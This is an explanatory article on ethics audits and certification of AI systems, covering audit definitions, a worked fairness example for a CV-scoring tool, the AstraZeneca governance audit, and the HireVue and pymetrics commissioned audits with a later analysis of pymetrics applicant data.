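# Ethical audits and certification of AI systems

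## What an ethics audit of an AI system examines

An AI ethics audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated ethical requirements such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The auditor then reports the findings. Some companies audit their own products or pay outsiders to do it, and some laws require an audit. Journalists and academics have also audited systems without asking the owner. Audited systems often influence decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan.

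From about 2016, companies and public bodies published principles on how people should and should not use AI, but adherence was voluntary. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, observed that the industry lacked the tools and incentives to turn such principles into verifiable criteria. Ethics audits came later and attempt to do this, with methods borrowed largely from accounting.

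### Audits, evaluations, assessments and certificates

The general definition of an audit comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Management systems are the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls its work. ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it satisfies the audit criteria, a set of specific requirements. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives a definition for AI that later researchers have borrowed. In this definition, the auditor also works from specific criteria, then reports findings and recommendations to the auditee (the organisation under audit), the public, or someone else, such as a regulator or a court.

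*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, found that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which leaves the parties with mismatched expectations. "Evaluation" is the loosest of these terms and covers any test or measurement of how a system behaves or how adequate its safeguards are. An evaluation may use the same techniques as an audit, but it need not have a pass mark or an independent tester. An impact assessment covers what a system might do to people, usually before anyone puts it to use. According to Computer Weekly, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, distinguished impact assessments, which anticipate effects on matters such as equality and human rights, from impact evaluations, which check for the same effects afterwards. Financial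 auditors treat a risk assessment as an early part of an audit, never as a substitute for it.

"Assurance" also comes from accounting. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for checking a system's outcomes after it goes live, and "assurance" for continuing work on both the outcomes and the process that led to them. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this auditing, and the broader use is more common.

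Certification goes further than an audit by providing what ISO calls "written assurance (a certificate)" from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates itself. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end in a damning report and no certificate. Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has formally recognised them as competent and impartial. ISO's *conformity assessment* page uses that term for every way of showing that something meets a requirement, but the EU AI Act uses it for one particular legal procedure.

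### Who carries out the audit

ISO distinguishes between first-, second- and third-party audits. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organisation checks itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation checks it, typically a customer auditing a supplier. Third-party audits are carried out by bodies that are neither the auditee nor its customer, such as certification bodies and regulators. An audit can still be third-party if the auditee pays for it, which is often the case.

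AI researchers often use the term "third party" differently from ISO. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call any contractor a second-party auditor and count only auditors with no contract with the organisation they audit as third parties. They would therefore class a certification firm hired by a software vendor as a second party, although ISO would class it as a third party. Their example of a third-party audit is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of a risk score that American courts used for defendants. ProPublica found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants.

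Internal auditors can see the code and the training data and can get faults repaired, but their employers rarely publish what they find. External auditors typically have only public information and the system's outputs to go on, according to *Ethics-based AI auditing*, a systematic literature review by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024). The label "internal" or "external" matters less than three questions Bogen raises about independence: whether the company controls which systems the auditor sees, which questions the auditor may ask, and what becomes public.

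### The parts of an audit

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants' CVs from 0 to 100. An employer buys it and invites everyone who scores 70 or more to an interview, and no recruiter opens the other CVs.

An auditor of this tool has to name the software version, the employer, the vacancies and the months under review, because a different cut-off or a retrained model may give different results. The audit also needs criteria. Bogen advises auditors to fix these, along with the range of acceptable results, before any test begins, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing a number they dislike. The evidence consists of records, test results and interviews that someone else could verify. ISO points out that auditors work with samples because time and money are limited, and that the choice of sample affects how much confidence the conclusion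 deserves.

Auditors first compare the evidence with each criterion and record a finding on whether the subject conforms. They then weigh all the findings together, in light of the audit's purpose, to reach a conclusion. They report both to the audit's reader, who may be the vendor's board, the employer, a regulator or the public. Under ISO's guidelines, auditors should also report serious obstacles and any disagreement with the auditee that they could not settle.

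The last part of an audit is a consequence, such as a repair, a refused certificate, a fine or a lost customer. An audit can lack this part most easily. In ISO's flow chart, follow-up appears in a dashed box because not every audit includes it.

### Four things to look at

Auditors of the same tool can examine different things. Mökander and Floridi distinguish between functionality audits of the rationale behind a decision, code audits of the source code, and impact audits of the effects of the outputs. Auditors can also examine the organisation itself.

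| Object of the audit | A question about the CV-scoring tool | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and function | Does a CV score say anything about who can do the job, and should it decide who gets an interview? | Design documents, job descriptions, interviews with developers |
| Model and data | Whose past CVs trained the model, and which details in a CV raise or lower the score? | Source code, training data, test runs |
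| Effects on people | Which applicants get interviews, and what happens to those who do not? | Outcome records by group, applicants' accounts |
| Governance | Who approved the tool, who watches it and who can switch it off? | Policies, minutes, budgets, staff interviews |

A good result on one part of an audit does not guarantee a good result on another. A vendor might keep perfect records and have an ethics committee that meets every month, while its model marks down CVs that mention a women's sports team. Or the model might have no detectable bias, but an employer might use it for a job it was never built to assess. An internal review of a model's effects can matter a great deal when someone acts on it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that Amazon dropped an experimental hiring algorithm after its own review found that the algorithm discriminated against women.

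### Fairness, from principle to finding

Ethical principles are too general to test. An expert group appointed by the European Commission named four for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Laine and colleagues summarise the group's account of fairness as having a substantive side (freedom from bias and discrimination, equal opportunity) and a procedural side (the ability to contest a decision and seek redress). An auditor of the CV-scoring tool has to choose part of this account and make it testable.

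Suppose an auditor is checking whether a hiring tool gives women and men equal opportunity. The criterion might be that the share of women the tool selects for interview must be at least 0.80 times the share of men. The ratio of the two shares is called the impact ratio, and the 0.80 threshold is a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines. To measure the ratio, the auditor counts applicants and invitations by sex. The evidence is the employer's records for one hiring round of 1,000 people and the judgments of a panel of recruiters, who read all 1,000 CVs without seeing the tool's scores and marked each applicant as qualified or not.

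| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified, according to the panel | 300 | 120 |
| Qualified and invited | 240 | 96 |
| Not qualified but invited | 30 | 28 |
| All invited | 270 (45%) | 124 (31%) |

The impact ratio is 31 divided by 45, or 0.69. This is below 0.80, so the tool does not meet the criterion.

The vendor objects, and the same table supports the objection. The tool invited 80% of the qualified men (240 of 300) and 80% of the qualified women (96 of 120), and it wrongly invited 10% of the unqualified in each group. The tool therefore passes if fairness means equal error rates, which is also a reasonable definition.

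No amount of engineering will satisfy both criteria in full here. Write q for the share of a group that is qualified, t for the share of qualified applicants whom the tool invites, and f for the share of unqualified applicants whom it invites. Then:

selection rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

For men this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and for women 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. When t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between the selection rates is the difference in q multiplied by (t − f), which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap closes only if both groups contain the same share of qualified people, or if t equals f, meaning the tool cannot distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. To match the men's selection rate of 45%, the tool would have to invite 180 women. Only 120 women are qualified, so at least 60 of those invited would be unqualified. The tool would then invite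 at least 21% of unqualified women, compared with 10% of unqualified men.

Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters, because the data don't determine the answer. An employer who trusts the panel's marks will lean towards equal error rates. Someone who distrusts the marks will object that equal error rates repeat the panel's choices. If the panel took "qualified" to mean five unbroken years of experience, for example, it failed many women for having had children. Mökander and Floridi call the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness "a fundamentally political question".

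The auditor also made smaller judgements, such as testing for differences by sex and not by age, disability or ethnicity, perhaps only because the employer held data on sex. With 1,000 applicants, a standard 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.58 to 0.82. This is strong evidence that women fare worse, but not quite conclusive evidence that the ratio is below 0.80, so the audit needs a rule for whether such a result counts as a pass or a failure.

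### Transparency and accountability

An audit examines transparency in the same steps. The European experts ask that AI systems be open about their capabilities and purposes, and that the people affected can get an explanation of decisions as far as possible. For the CV-scoring tool, a criterion might be that every rejected applicant receives a notice within two weeks saying that software scored the CV and giving the main reasons for the score. The auditor draws 50 rejections, counts how many applicants got a notice, and checks the stated reasons against the factors that determined the score. If six notices are missing, the criterion is clearly not met. Interpreting "as far as possible" requires a value judgement, because a full account of the scoring would help applicants contest a decision but would also help them game the tool and help competitors copy it. An engineer and a rejected applicant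 may also disagree about what counts as an explanation.

Evidence of accountability is mostly about people. A criterion could require a named manager with the authority to suspend the tool, and a way for applicants to have a human being reconsider their CVs. Good evidence of either would be a complaint traced from receipt to outcome, or a record of the manager having once stopped the software. An organisation chart is weak evidence because, as one auditor in the interview study below explained, a company can appoint someone to check for algorithmic bias and give that person neither budget nor tools. The auditor also has to judge who should answer for a bad rejection. The vendor built the model and the employer chose the cut-off of 70, so an audit of only one of them can leave each blaming the other.

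### Ethics-based auditing and its admitted limits

Mökander and Floridi named this kind of work ethics-based auditing and define it as a structured process that assesses whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. It concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with existing regulation. Its purpose is to "identify, visualise, and communicate" the values a system already embodies, not to codify ethics. The auditor's role is to make sure that someone has asked the right questions. They want audits to run continuously, consider the wider setting in which people use the system, and inform its design.

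Laine and colleagues contrast Mökander and Floridi's definition with one from Brown and co-authors, for whom an ethical audit assesses an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders. If the CV-scoring vendor's only published principle is that identical CVs receive identical scores, an audit for consistency with that principle can pass the tool while women with career breaks keep losing interviews, a problem that an audit starting from harm would find. Mökander and Floridi's approach gives the auditor something definite to check, but its value depends on who wrote the principles, and a company that writes its own can make them easy to meet. Critics call the result "audit theatre", an appearance of scrutiny that leaves out what matters.

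Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on ethics audits. Some are conceptual and will not go away, because people disagree on high-level principles, values conflict, and any simplified account of a complex system loses information. Others are technical, and Mökander and Floridi expect research to ease them. For example, a laboratory test may not predict how a system behaves with real applicants. A third group comes from money and power. Audits can burden some sectors more than others, an auditee can behave differently under test, and a company may be powerful enough to ignore a flaw that an audit has exposed. The rest are institutional, since it is unclear who audits whom and auditors may not get the access they need. Mökander and Floridi propose that governments keep the ultimate power to punish and to authorise independent agencies to do the auditing. This is a large concession, since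 it makes a voluntary practice depend on the state to enforce it.

### What auditors were doing in 2022, and since

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) approached 100 AI ethics auditors and interviewed 34. The interviewees came from 23 organisations in seven countries: the United States, Spain, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and Singapore. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies and five employed internal auditors. Thirteen of the 23 were start-ups. Ten offered governance audits, five offered audits of algorithms, four offered both and four sold software tools.

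The study came out in December 2024, but it describes AI auditing as it was between April and August 2022, when the interviews took place. ChatGPT did not exist then, the EU AI Act was still a proposal, and New York City's audit law for hiring software had not yet taken effect.

Most interviewees said that their clients sought audits because of regulation, or the expectation of it. Reputation was the next most common reason. The work followed the stages of a financial audit. During planning, the auditor and client negotiated the scope. In the performing stage, auditors mainly identified risks and validated models, and their most common fairness work was testing for bias. In the reporting stage, they almost always produced a technical document. Engagements lasted from a few weeks to more than a year.

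Ethics audits follow the same stages as accounting audits, but they are less alike than this suggests. The auditors interviewed talked mostly to data scientists, engineers, and risk or legal staff, and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. Many had no measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had not considered the question until the interviewers asked. Their reports went almost entirely to readers inside the client company. When performance and fairness conflicted, the auditors left the client to choose the thresholds and models, and so to make the value judgement shown in the CV example.

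Many of the obstacles were mundane. Clients could not say where their data were or which data had trained which model. One British auditor said, "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits." Some interviewees doubted that their mix of auditing and consulting was "true" auditing, and Schiff and colleagues agree that most external audits did not yet meet the usual standards of independence and open reporting. They see this as a stage of development rather than a failure, which is a generous view, though it was reasonable in 2022. The evidence is also skewed, because two thirds of those approached did not take part, everyone interviewed worked in the private sector, and the researchers relied on auditors' descriptions of their audits and did not examine the reports.

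An earlier survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues drew 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an AI audit, and found few widely adopted standards. Schiff's later interviewees could name dozens of regulations, draft standards and frameworks. In 2024, Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 auditors and found plenty of tools for evaluating AI but not enough to support accountability in practice. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that result and adds that existing audit frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method, so two auditors who follow different frameworks may not be measuring the same thing.

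Auditors still seem to talk to a narrow range of people. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that most approaches to evaluating AI concentrate on technical staff. Their procedure includes interview questions for everyone from company leaders to affected communities. They have tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and they describe the results as early evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how AI components work together and with their surroundings, found that policy roles were involved in 17.2% of the audits and management roles in 10.3%. These figures come from published accounts and cover more than ethics audits, so they are only a rough guide to commercial practice.

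None of these later works repeats Schiff's questions about success and public reporting, and it is not known whether auditors have improved on either since 2022. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the same organisation as Bogen's survey, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know.

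## AstraZeneca: a year inside a company's ethics audit

In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca let outsiders watch its ethics audit, which companies rarely do. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for the audit and went through it, and they describe what they saw in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge, England, then had more than 76,000 employees. It used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and decide which reports of side effects needed attention first.

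### The principles and the reasons for an audit

In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published five principles for data and AI. Systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A compliance document expanded each principle into a few sentences. On fairness, for example, the company said it would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and treat people equitably. This is more specific than "fair", but an auditor would still have to decide whom the data must include before failing a dataset.

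AstraZeneca also wrote an online playbook for staff, set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI and started an internal advice service. Unlike these measures, the audit involved an outside assessor.

No law required the audit. Its most obvious purpose was to find out how far the company had adopted its own principles, but Mökander and Floridi describe other motives too. Published principles help the company's brand, and the processes it uses to show that it follows them help it comply with current laws and prepare for new ones. Governance projects can also bring a department more money and authority.

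### What the auditors examined

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi, who had signed a non-disclosure agreement, identify the auditor only as "a leading professional services firm". This was a third-party audit in ISO's sense, although AstraZeneca commissioned it.

The auditors reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, then looked more closely at selected projects that developed or used it. They wanted to know whether the company's processes were sound and complete, and whether staff followed them. They interviewed managers and developers and reviewed a sample of documents. For individual projects, they asked how the team had collected, cleaned and processed its data. They did not review source code or datasets, or test any system's outputs. This surprised some employees, one of whom said, "I don't see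 what this has to do with AI?"

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three to four people working full-time. Mökander and Floridi nevertheless call it "relatively light-touch". About four full-time staff had also worked on introducing AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

The auditors reported to decision-makers inside AstraZeneca. Most of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues later interviewed also reported to internal decision-makers. Mökander and Floridi describe several weaknesses in how AstraZeneca governed AI. Departments understood risk differently, nobody had a full list of the company's AI systems, and some staff did not know about the compliance document. Mökander and Floridi do not reproduce the auditors' conclusions or give scores, a list of projects or a count of failures.

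### Common standards in a decentralised company

AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently, and each could develop its own AI governance as long as it respected the published principles. The research and development (R&D) division built many of its own AI systems and had a central office to manage its data. The commercial division mostly used analytics software as a sales tool, and its data work was scattered. R&D staff tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of financial losses or broken contracts. Because of this difference, the company's labels of low, medium and high risk for AI systems could mean different things in different divisions.

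Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same audit procedure everywhere to check compliance with laws and regulations, and adapting it locally when the auditor is asking open questions about risk. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, draw a different lesson from the same company. Three of the five co-authors worked in AstraZeneca's data office. The group argues that a multinational cannot always audit every division against the same substantive standards, because regulations differ between countries and sectors. They would instead put every division through a common risk audit and let local managers justify their own arrangements. Such an audit could cover the whole company but would not show that any two divisions met the same standard.

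Software from outside suppliers was even harder to audit. The compliance document called for inclusive training data, but neither AstraZeneca nor its auditors could fully see what data suppliers had used. When asked about the training data for one system, an employee said, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." An employer that buys the CV-scoring tool would have the same problem. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its principles only to systems it builds itself, staff may send the riskiest projects to outside partners. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions and contracts.

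### Deciding what counts as AI

AstraZeneca's staff disagreed about which systems the principles covered. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," objected one manager, who described the work as large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. According to Mökander and colleagues, the company spent "countless meetings" on the question.

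The playbook listed the kinds of system it covered, with examples, rather than giving a strict definition. The same mathematics could be in or out of scope, depending on how the company used the result. A t-test, which checks whether the difference between two groups' averages could be due to chance, was out of scope when a researcher ran one during data analysis, but an automated statistical test was in scope if it informed decisions about people, such as which arm of a clinical trial a patient should join.

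This approach helped employees classify the systems they already knew about, but it did not produce an inventory of the company's AI. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify and select projects for closer review. This is a serious weakness, because control over which systems the auditor sees is one of Bogen's tests of independence. A manager who believes a team does no AI work will not put any of its projects forward. Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone hid a bad project, but this way of selecting projects would not prevent it, and the reviewed projects may not be typical.

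### Getting employees to use the principles

AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles, consulting employees and outside experts, and another year to introduce them across the business. During the audit, "pockets of the organisation" still did not know about the compliance document. Mökander and Floridi found that employees were more receptive when they could see how the principles helped with their daily work. One said that working with the ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing an AI system. Support from senior executives also helped, but staff were less likely to accept a procedure that seemed to duplicate an existing one.

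The approaching audit also led managers to talk to their teams about the principles, and business areas to develop governance processes so that they could show they were following those principles. Several interviewees worried that the company was concentrating too much on the audit. The preparation may have done more good than the auditors' report, but it also meant that the auditors saw the company after a long effort to get ready for them. The case study ends with the evaluation of the audit, so it does not show whether the new processes lasted.

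### Measuring the results

The auditors asked staff open questions instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. They asked whether the company had rules about when and how to use AI, and what evidence could show that a system was fair. Mökander and Floridi thought the most useful moments came when the company's experts and the auditors discussed how to measure the properties of a particular model. They conclude that the main purpose of metrics in this work is to prompt ethical discussion and inform design choices, rather than to decide whether a system is "ethical". They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people treat it as a target.

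A single score can mislead. In the CV-scoring example, two reasonable measures of fairness gave opposite results. But auditors are supposed to compare evidence with criteria, and here they were still discussing with the company what would count as evidence of fairness, so no project could clearly fail. This part of the work was closer to consultancy, and it left the company without a number it could track from year to year. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how companies can measure and demonstrate success in governing AI.

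### What a governance audit can show, and what a model test can show

*Can AI be Auditable?* describes Gender Shades, a well-known 2018 study in which the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested finished products from companies including IBM and Microsoft that classified people's gender from photographs. Using a diverse set of faces, they found large differences in accuracy between groups. The AstraZeneca auditors could not have found a fault like this, because they did not run any systems. Buolamwini and Gebru, however, could not tell from their test who had approved the software or whether anyone had checked it for bias before release.

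The two methods would also answer different questions about the CV-scoring tool:

| Question | Governance audit | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the release of a faulty version? | Can answer, from staff roles and past decisions | Cannot answer |
| Did the vendor check this version for bias? | Can answer, from the vendor's records | Cannot answer |
| Will the vendor check the next version? | Can show that a rule exists and that staff have followed it so far | Cannot answer |
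| Does this version give women lower scores than equally qualified men? | Can only show what the vendor found, if it looked | Can answer, with suitable CVs |
| Do career breaks lower an applicant's score? | Can only show what the vendor found, if it looked | Can answer, if the tester thinks to try it |

Mökander and Floridi see the two methods as complementary. They point out that a process audit needs less access to confidential code and data, and that it can improve systems the company has not yet built. They accept that an audit with no technical tests cannot verify claims about how an AI system affects people over time.

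### The strength of the evidence

The study covers one company that agreed to give researchers access. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship that the University of Oxford administered, and at least three of its employees commented on drafts of the paper. Mökander and Floridi disclose the funding, acknowledge that such ties can create pressure to report good news, and state that the research was academically independent. They found interviewees partly through other interviewees and took notes without recording the conversations. The unflattering details, such as the missing inventory and staff who had not heard of the rules, are probably the most reliable, since neither the company nor the researchers had an obvious reason to invent them.

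There is no evidence that the audit made any patient safer or any AI system fairer. Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not try to measure its effects. They interviewed people involved in the audit, not patients or trial participants. In the doctoral thesis that includes this case, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) also sets aside whether a company sincerely intends to follow its principles. He assumes from the start that a well-designed audit can help bring about good outcomes but never guarantee them.

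Mökander and Floridi consider AstraZeneca "highly representative" of large firms that have adopted AI principles, such as Google and BMW. The article written with AstraZeneca's staff suggests that drug companies start with advantages, including long experience with sensitive data and close regulation. If so, a company in a less regulated industry may find an audit harder than AstraZeneca did.

### Later cases

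AstraZeneca was still decentralised four years after the audit. Its chief data officer, Brian Dummann, said in CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025) that no central group decides which AI projects go ahead. The company had placed AI governance within its existing data office, which fits Mökander and Floridi's advice to build on existing structures. In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca’s AI Strategy* (2025), Dummann described plans to combine separate privacy, security and AI reviews into one assessment, and to shorten processes from weeks or months to hours or days. Both accounts come from a company executive, and neither article mentions the 2021 audit.

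A study at the luxury-goods group LVMH found similar problems. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) assessed AI governance in a group of more than 50 largely independent business units, in a project due to run from June 2024 to May 2025. The units shared an AI charter but interpreted it differently, struggled to put its principles into practice and were inconsistent about who was accountable for risk. LVMH's side of the team chose which AI systems to review, favouring frequently used or high-risk ones, so the assessors again depended on the company's choice. The review also excluded systems from outside suppliers, which AstraZeneca's auditors had found especially hard to examine. Five of the nine co-authors worked for LVMH, so this evidence has some of the same limits as the AstraZeneca study.

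Small companies can have trouble reaching their own developers too. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. The start-up's AI management system was certified, but this did not ensure that developers knew what the EU AI Act might require of individual products. In a workshop, the developers discussed 14 requirements based on the Act. They prioritized those that helped users or their own work, and saw requirements meant for outside verification as box-ticking. Unlike the AstraZeneca study, this one followed up on what the company did next about three of the requirements.

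Newer audit methods still rely heavily on interviews with the organisation's own staff. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes a method in which auditors ask a project's organisational and technical leads 218 questions on 68 topics over at least four interviews. Auditors speak to users or other people affected by the system only if they consider it necessary and relevant.

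## HireVue and pymetrics: audits commissioned by the company being audited

In early 2021 HireVue and pymetrics, two American vendors of hiring software, published audits that they had paid for. Both vendors used algorithms to assess job applicants for employers, and both audits were favourable. HireVue's auditor worked mostly from documents and interviews, while pymetrics' auditors read the source code and tried to trick the software. AstraZeneca's auditors, by contrast, tested no software, and the company kept their findings internal.

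### The HireVue audit

HireVue scored job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, HireVue judged applicants with a secret algorithm and falsely denied using facial recognition.

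HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a popular book on the harm algorithms can do. ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020, and HireVue released the eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), in January 2021.

The audit covered only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including students recruited on campus. HireVue's algorithms scored each candidate on eight competencies, such as adaptability and dependability, and employers ranked candidates by these scores. The top group went on to an interview, a human reviewer considered the middle group, and the bottom group got no further. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue built to predict results a client chose, such as sales.

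ORCAA called its method "an extended conversation". It read HireVue's documents and asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and what that would mean for them. These people included HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA put their concerns on a grid it called an Ethical Matrix and discussed with HireVue which ones were most pressing. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) adds that the auditors tried the games as if they were candidates. But ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models directly, according to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021), in which the American think tank Brookings compared the two audits.

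ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It relied on HireVue's own tests for discrimination, which compared pass rates by race, ethnicity, gender and age. HireVue's policy was not to release an assessment if the impact ratio was clearly below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. If the evidence was inconclusive, HireVue advised clients not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone. ORCAA published no impact ratios for actual assessments.

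HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they had too little content. An analysis prompted by conversations during the audit found that this share differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap in who went to a human reviewer, but it does not show that the candidates were better off. The algorithm may have given some of them low scores when a human reviewer would have been more sympathetic.

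ORCAA listed this and clearer instructions for candidates among four changes that HireVue had completed since the audit. A study of how accents affected scores was still in progress. ORCAA relied on HireVue's reports of progress on all these changes and did not check them. It also stated that its work was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms".

### How HireVue presented the report

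In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's favourable conclusion and said the audit covered a "representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one. The press release also left out ORCAA's statement that the audit was not comprehensive. In *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's website, Zuloaga (2021) called the assessment both "representative" and "challenging".

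Anyone who wanted to compare these descriptions with the report had to get it from HireVue. ORCAA's announcement, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to the company to download it. Readers had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Brookings called this a non-disclosure agreement and said HireVue had misrepresented the audit.

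On the same day, HireVue announced that it had stopped analyzing visual data, such as candidates' facial movements, in new assessments. Headlines such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked the two announcements, but HireVue presented them as separate, and ORCAA confirmed that the phase-out began before the audit. HireVue said its language analysis had improved so much that visual data added little.

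### The pymetrics audit

Applicants screened by pymetrics played online games meant to measure traits such as attention and appetite for risk. For each job, the company had 50 to 100 of the client's successful employees play the same games, then trained a model to find applicants who played like them. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had given their gender and ethnicity. The company said every model it released had an impact ratio above 0.80 for this group.

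Researchers from Northeastern University in Boston checked that claim in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published their account, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, in March 2021. They called the work a "cooperative audit" because outsiders conducted it with the company's help.

A contract that the university and pymetrics had signed in March 2020 set the audit's scope. The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule (the 0.80 threshold), the company's categories of race and gender, or its decision to test for bias after training a model. They also agreed not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black men or Asian women. They did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. Nor did they audit the annual checks that pymetrics ran on models already in use.

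Within these limits, the auditors had unusually good access. They received source code and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed client projects. The auditors also received the full data for one of those projects. The company, which had more than 600 active client projects that year, selected the seven itself, five of them at random. It knew the auditors would examine how it trained and tested models, perhaps with fake data, but it did not know which tests they planned.

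The auditors investigated five questions:

| Question | What the auditors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code that calculates impact ratios | Yes, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use gender or ethnicity as an input? | Examined the training code and data | No, only the bias tests use them |
| Could a client's bad data get a biased model past the tests? | Supplied deliberately distorted employee data | No attack succeeded. The software either removed the bias or could not produce a model that passed |
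| Could an employee release a biased model? | Reviewed the software and staff procedures | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist had to review the model and a checklist of more than 100 questions |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game data hide bias? | Repeated the bias tests with other methods of filling the gaps | Missing data varied between groups, but the model still passed |

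The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to the limits they had described. They could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. The group consisted of past players, most of whom had applied to other employers.

The payment terms protected the auditors' independence to some extent. Pymetrics paid the university through a grant, in full, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish anything except confidential code, data and manuals, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any fault. Wilson posted the contract, the budget and the final report online in *Algorithm Audits*. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues removed a section on model training from the report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, at the company's request. The March 2021 paper had eight co-authors, four of whom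 worked for pymetrics, but only the university team wrote the final report.

### What happened to real applicants

Five years later, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested what the auditors had left out. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company provided the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

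Bommasani and colleagues pooled the applicants who had stated their race and found that pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, and the company's own researchers had also found nothing of concern in pooled figures. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 10.6% had an impact ratio below 0.80 and a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions met both criteria, and those positions received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

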